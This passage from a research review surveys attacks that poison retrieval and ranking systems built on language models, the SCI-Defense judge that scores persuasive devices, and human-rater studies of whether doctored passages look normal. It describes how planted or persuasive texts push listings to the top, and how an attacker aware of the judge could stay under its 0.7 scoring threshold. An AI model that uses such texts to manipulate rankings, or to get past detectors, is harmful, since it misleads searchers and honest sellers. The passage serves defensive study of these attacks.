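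In their example, about a fictional sport in the *Harry Potter* books, the attacker wants the system to say that the Slytherin team has the ball. The trained model wrote three short sentences that all give this answer, one missing a verb and another with a stray "the". The text is repetitive and clumsy, which a reward for low perplexity allows, although Hu and colleagues describe it as natural.

Random splitting during training may also encourage the repetition. Retrieval systems often cut documents into chunks, and a cut can fall in the middle of the attacker's text. During training, Hu and colleagues split each text at random and reward it according to its more effective half. A text that gives the answer several times is more likely to survive such a cut. Repetition also lowers perplexity, so in this case it helps with both retrieval and fluency.

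The texts averaged about 31 words, versus 115 for the strongest competing attack, and even retrievers not used in training returned them for nearly every question. Hu and colleagues report that the fluency reward was needed to minimize grammatical errors and inconsistencies. They did not add a separate readability judge like the one used in adversarial decoding.

### SCI-Defense: judging whether a text is written to persuade

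If readable text can carry an attack, a judge needs to look for something other than bad writing. In SCI-Defense, Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge how strongly a text is written to persuade. The system protects a language-model ranker that orders about ten product listings or web passages at a time.

The main attacks come from CORE, a method that appends an argument to a listing and rewrites the argument up to five times, stopping if the listing ranks first. One version imitates step-by-step reasoning and the other a customer review. In one example, a review added to the listing for a car-engine hose described trying several named rivals, explained how each had failed and recommended the attacker's hose. The listing moved from tenth place to first. Such text is fluent, readable and on topic, which gives the earlier filters little to detect.

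SCI-Defense checks every text in three ways and flags it if any check fires:

- The perplexity gate scores ten-token windows with GPT-2.
- The relevance gate compares a listing with its competitors. It looks for an unusual density of query words, specifications and suggested uses, for unusual closeness to the query and for claims that contradict the listing's star rating.
- The judge, GPT-4o mini, scores five persuasive devices from 0 to 1: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors and a narrative that leads the reader to one choice.

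The judge's instructions include an acceptable and a manipulative example of each device. For instance, a plain "4.3 stars, 500 ratings" should score low, while a claim that everyone is switching to the product should score high. The judge does not assess whether claims are true.

The five scores $s_j$ are combined into

$$S = \max\Big(\sum_{j} w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big), \qquad b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65),$$

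where the weights $w_j$ add up to one, $m$ is the highest of the five scores and $b$ counts only when $m$ is at least 0.65. The judge flags a text when $S$ reaches 0.55. Since it scores in steps of 0.1, one device at 0.8 is enough, because that gives 0.59, while one at 0.7 gives 0.53. In practice this rule makes nearly all the decisions. A device reached 0.8 in 92.9% of the CORE attacks and in 0.89% of honest texts.

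SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews in a set of 1,152 attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved a listing or page into the top three. The next table shows how much each part of the system contributed.

| Configuration | Reasoning texts caught | Reviews caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.20% |
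| Judge alone | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.89% |
| Perplexity and relevance gates, no judge | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| All checks, judge ignores narrative | 58.7% | 40.1% | 1.08% |
| All checks, judge ignores attacks on competitors | 76.9% | 94.6% | 1.20% |
| All checks, judge ignores authority | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.50% |

Only the judge helps detect these attacks, and the other two gates just add false positives. A perplexity filter tuned by itself did little better than the perplexity gate, catching 2.8% of the reasoning texts and 5.4% of the reviews while flagging 1.3% of honest texts.

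How many attacks a language model catches depends heavily on what it is asked to look for. Yu and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as an ordinary safety classifier, which looks for harmful content, and it caught at most 0.3% of the same attacks. The choice of question may also help explain why the model did poorly against *MIRAGE*, where it was asked to recognise poisoned documents in general, though those documents were also written for a different purpose.

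Detection was much weaker on web passages than on Amazon listings. The system caught 97.5% of reasoning texts and every review on Amazon listings, but only 50.0% of reasoning texts and 77.1% of reviews on web passages. An argument for choosing an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch, and the missed texts had low scores for attacking competitors. The web test was small, with 96 attacks of each kind.

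A false positive rate of 1.2% is low compared with most filters in this research, but it still affects many rankings. If errors were independent, about one in nine lists of ten honest listings would have at least one listing demoted. If one listing in 100 is manipulated, about 44% of the flags will be correct, and if one in 1,000 is, only about 7% will be.

### Attacks that do not argue

The two weaker gates are meant for attacks that contain no persuasion, and they help a little against those. The judge caught 8.3% of listings stuffed with search terms, and the relevance gate raised the total to 25.0%. The judge flagged none of 1,776 texts from StealthRank, an attack that optimises strings for both rank and fluency, while the perplexity gate caught 22% of them. StealthRank's fluency term therefore did not fully protect it from a filter that measures perplexity over short windows, even at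 the very lenient threshold of 20,000.

Some readable attacks got past all three checks. One lists every possible user and setting for a product, beginning with phrases like "Whether you're a DIY enthusiast or a professional mechanic". It improved the listing's rank for 17.5% of queries, and SCI-Defense caught it 0.8% of the time. SCI-Defense caught 70% of rewrites that added invented expert quotations, but only about 3% of those that added statistics and 2% of those that only made the text sound more certain. These rewrites rarely reached the top three, so the missed texts were much weaker attacks than CORE's.

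### Attackers who know the judge

Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the defence. The tests that came closest to an adaptive attack used the shortened texts, which lost most of their effect on ranking, and texts that gently blend several kinds of persuasion. SCI-Defense caught 25.8% of the gentle texts, which moved only six of 120 listings into the top three. Neither attack used the judge's scores to improve its text, and Yu and colleagues leave a full test against an attacker who knows the system to future work.

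Such an attacker might exploit the scoring rule, since a text with three devices at 0.7 and the other two at zero scores 0.53 and passes. The attacker could run the published instructions on GPT-4o mini and keep rewriting until no device scored above 0.7, much as adversarial decoding uses one model's readability judgments to get past another's. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch this text but raise the false positive rate to 2.5%. Nobody has measured how much rank the attacker would lose by arguing less forcefully.

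Keeping the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret might help. With the same instructions, the judge's scores on 180 texts hardly varied between runs, so an attacker could predict them. But when Yu and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, the decision stayed the same across all five scorings for only 71.7% of the texts. An attacker could not be sure of passing an unknown version, but an honest seller near the threshold could not be sure either.

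Replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o as the judge changed only 1.1% of decisions in a test of 720 texts. Both models come from OpenAI, and GPT-4o mini also wrote the attacks and ranked the listings, so the attacks may have been easier to detect because their style was similar to the judge's own. Detection could be less accurate on text written by another company's model.

Some attackers already check their own text this way. *CamoDocs* (2026) runs its planted documents through a coherence filter before using them, and reports that the documents lose only a little readability. SCI-Defense is already in commercial use at TopCited.ai, a company listed among its authors' affiliations.

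## What human readers notice (2022 to 2026)

The language-model judges described above stand in for human readers, but several teams that build ranking attacks have also asked people, usually two or three graduate students, whether doctored text looks normal. Readers usually notice a trigger that is nonsense or out of place, but results vary widely between studies, and most samples are too small to show that any trigger goes unnoticed.

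### Fluent text in the wrong place

PAT's two constraints require a trigger to be fluent and to fit the passage. To test them, *Order-Disorder* recruited three doctoral students in information science, all with more than three years' experience in language-processing tasks. For each method, they read 50 passages with a trigger added to the front and marked each passage as normal or visibly altered. They also rated the fluency of the trigger alone from 1 to 5. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

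| Trigger | Judged normal | Kappa | Fluency of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, both constraints | 70% | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| PAT, fluency only | 14% | 0.67 | 3.62 |
| PAT, consistency only | 14% | 0.67 | 3.18 |
| PAT, no constraints | 12% | 0.63 | 2.68 |
| Query insertion | 10% | 0.56 | 4.78 |

The students noticed 90% of the pasted queries, even though these had the highest fluency score. A question about a volcano makes sense by itself, but not at the start of a passage about an eighteenth-century war. Readers notice text that does not fit the passage, and a trigger's own perplexity does not measure that fit. Fitting the passage was not enough to hide a trigger either, since the students noticed 86% of those made with only the consistency constraint.

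Without the consistency constraint, PAT put almost twice as many passages into MiniLM's top 100, but the share of passages the students noticed rose from 30% to 86%.

The 70% is surprisingly high given the triggers PAT produces. In the paper's example about the war, the trigger is "is known as torvolf" with both constraints and "type known as torvolf" with consistency alone. Both look odd before a sentence that begins "This went on from 1754". One example is weak evidence, but the students' ratings also lack a baseline, because the published results include no untouched passages.

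### The same attacks, other raters

Later studies added that baseline and tested some of the same attacks again. Chen and colleagues had two raters judge each of 32 passages per method. The raters were computer science graduate students who understood how ranking attacks work. In their study of RELEVANT, the attack on groups of queries, Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 documents per method. In the EMPRA study, two annotators judged 32 passages per method and also saw the query. The table gives the share judged normal, with each column named after the attack that the study introduced.

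| Text | PAT | IDEM | RELEVANT | EMPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 69% | 89% | 50% |
| Query insertion | 10% | 36% | – | 50% |
| Brittle-BERT | – | 50% | – | 47% |
| PRADA | – | 45% | 62% | 42% |
| PAT | 70% | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| IDEM, 500 sentences | – | 64% | – | 63% |
| RELEVANT trigger | – | – | 82% | – |
| EMPRA | – | – | – | 59% |

Chen and colleagues' raters thought that 31% of the untouched passages had been attacked. Web passages are often messy, and six of every seven passages in the test had been doctored, which would make raters suspicious. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for untouched text. Brittle-BERT's gibberish, which doubles or triples a passage's perplexity, scored only 19 percentage points below untouched passages, while pasted queries scored 33 points below.

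With 32 passages and two judgements of each, a score near 50% has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. IDEM's 64% is compatible with readers noticing none of its sentences or a fair number of them. Another sample could easily change the order of Brittle-BERT, PRADA and PAT.

RELEVANT's annotators were better at telling altered documents from genuine ones. They judged 5% of documents with randomly inserted query words to be normal, compared with 89% of untouched ones. For documents with RELEVANT's triggers, the figure was 82% with the naturalness constraint and 14% without it, so the constraint hid most of the triggers while reducing the attack's successes by 7% to 13%. The 7-point gap between documents with these constrained triggers and untouched ones amounts to three or four documents out of 50, too few to tell whether readers can notice the triggers. For the attack's synonym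 version, annotators judged 75% of documents normal with the constraint and 34% without it.

PAT again did better than its wording would suggest. Annotators judged 73% of its documents normal, even though its trigger for the hotel page was mostly broken words. That page opens with menu text, including "Skip to main content Account Sign in". A few strange words probably attract less attention at the top of a raw web page than at the start of a clean paragraph.

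EMPRA's annotators marked half of the untouched passages as manipulated, the same share as for passages with pasted queries and a larger share than for EMPRA's own passages. Their ratings cannot show that EMPRA is hard to notice, because they hardly distinguished any attack from genuine text. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5, but they barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.02 for the untouched passages and 0.01 for EMPRA's), so the average ratings, all between 3.3 and 3.7, are almost uninformative. The annotators flagged 53% of Brittle-BERT's passages and 50% of the untouched ones, although the linguistic acceptability classifier had easily separated the two groups on the same sample.

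For CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues list no human rating among their measures of naturalness, so it is unclear whether readers would notice its sentences.

### Does PAT's disguise pay?

PAT raises a document's ranking far less than query insertion does, so the main reason to use it is that people notice it less often. They noticed it 60 percentage points less often than inserted queries in PAT's own study, but only 19 points less often in IDEM's and 5 in EMPRA's.

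Whether PAT or pasting in the query works better can depend on who rates the passages. If ranking well and escaping notice are independent, the first study's ratings and its success rates against MiniLM imply that 11% of PAT's passages would reach the top 100 unnoticed, compared with 9% of those with pasted queries. With the ratings from IDEM's study, the figures are 8% for PAT and 32% for pasted queries.

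### An agreement score of 0.11

Chen and colleagues also tested IDEM with 100 candidate sentences instead of 500. Raters judged 78% of those passages normal, more than the 69% for untouched ones. But kappa for this group was only 0.11, the lowest in the study. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who each call 78% of passages normal, without looking at them, will agree on about 66%. A kappa of 0.11 means that they actually agreed on about 69%, or roughly 22 of the 32 passages when chance alone would give 21.

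Chen and colleagues consider the low kappa reasonable, since raters will struggle to agree about an attack that is hard to see. That is partly right, because raters who find no sign of an attack can only guess. But kappa was 0.44 for untouched passages, which contain no attack, so the raters agreed fairly often on which genuine passages looked suspicious. Kappa was 0.54 for IDEM with 500 sentences, the same method with more candidates to choose from.

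The kappa of 0.11 may be low by chance, since with 32 passages its margin of error is more than 0.4 in either direction. The 78% is weak evidence that IDEM's passages look more natural than genuine ones, because the difference is three passages and the two raters mostly disagreed about which ones looked attacked.

### Readability for people and for GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the readability score that guides adversarial decoding matches what people find readable. They took 20 ordinary chatbot instructions and generated text for each at seven target scores. Three college students and GPT-4o, who were not asked to look for attacks, rated the texts from 0 (completely unreadable) to 5 (very easy to read). The students saw the texts in random order without the scores and were told to ignore whether a text was complete.

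| Readability score | GPT-4o's mean rating | Students' mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| −0.10 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.00 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 3.92 |
| 0.10 | 2.80 | 4.18 |
| 0.15 | 3.55 | 4.22 |

Both sets of ratings rise at every step, so the score tracks readability. Zhang and colleagues call the correlation high but report neither a coefficient nor how closely the students agreed with each other.

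The students' ratings were furthest above GPT-4o's at 0.05, where the attack stops rewarding readability. Above that point, GPT-4o's average rose by 1.45 points and the students' by only 0.30. This cutoff is therefore at about the level where people stop seeing much improvement. A filter that uses GPT-4o can apply a stricter standard than these readers did, but it would also reject many genuine passages.

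The texts in this test did not have to match any query. A trigger that repeats a brand name four times might seem stranger to people than these texts, even with the same readability score.

### SilentRetrieval: ten raters and 600 documents

Qian ran the largest human test, on SilentRetrieval, which edits a genuine passage to prepare it for a false claim, then adds the claim in the same style. With the claim added, the edited passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries, compared with 38.2% for the unedited passage.

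Requiring fluency reduced this attack's success rate fairly little. Raising the perplexity limit from 50 to 80 increased the rate only to 87.9%. Lowering the limit to 30 reduced the rate to 76.3%, but the documents then had a mean perplexity of 24.7, below that of genuine passages.

Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 150 documents of each of four kinds, in random order. They scored fluency, coherence, factual plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Qian counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (maximum 1), was 0.74.

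| Document | Fluency | Coherence | Plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' attack | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

Annotators flagged 22 of SilentRetrieval's 150 documents and 11 of 150 genuine ones. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but Qian warns against reading this as proof that the documents are indistinguishable. With 150 documents per group, a test has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, and raising that to 80% would take about 285 per group. The result is compatible with anything from almost no difference to one of about 14 percentage points.

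The average ratings are probably better evidence than the flags, which don't capture changes in suspicion below the cut-off. SilentRetrieval's documents scored worse than genuine text on all four questions. Qian does not report how much the ratings varied between documents, but if suspiciousness had a standard deviation of about one point, the gap of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors. Taken together, the annotators could probably tell the two kinds of document apart, even though they flagged few of SilentRetrieval's documents as suspicious.

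The widest gap was in plausibility, at 0.67 points. That fits the attack, since each document ends with a false claim. One attributes "Bohemian Rhapsody" to Elton John, which would alert a reader who knows the song even if the sentence is fluent.

Qian also ran automatic checks on these attacks. The next table compares the human flags with those from a GPT-2 perplexity filter (threshold 50) and from GPT-4 used as a filter.

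| Check | Zhong and colleagues' attack | PoisonedRAG | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.3% | 56.7% | 14.7% |
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 71.4% | 14.2% |

The perplexity filter would discard just under 5% of genuine passages, since 95% of them have a perplexity below 48.6. It caught more of the two clumsier attacks than the annotators did, with fewer false alarms. The annotators did better only on SilentRetrieval, which Qian designed to keep perplexity below that threshold. GPT-4's results resemble the annotators', but without a false positive rate for GPT-4, it is unclear which was more accurate.

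### Raters who expect an attack

Except in the readability test, raters had to decide whether text looked altered or suspicious, and most of what they read had been altered. Raters looking for tampering read slowly and notice oddities that someone skimming search results for an answer would miss. But they also mistake ordinary typos and fragments for tampering, as the scores for untouched passages show.

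Searchers also know what they searched for, but of the studies that asked about manipulation, only EMPRA's describes showing annotators the query. A passage about a colonial war can look normal by itself and still be obviously out of place in the results of a search about volcanoes. The searcher would reject it without noticing the trigger, but the page would already have taken a better page's place in the results.

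None of these studies tested ordinary people while they searched, or the professional raters who judge results for search companies. Qian came closest to a real-world check by asking three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience whether 150 planted passages, formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, would survive Wikipedia's volunteer review of new pages. They expected 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages to survive, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of those from Zhong and colleagues' attack. Agreement between the volunteers had a kappa of 0.68. The test included no genuine paragraphs, and the volunteers could not see an account's history or the rest of the page, as real reviewers can.
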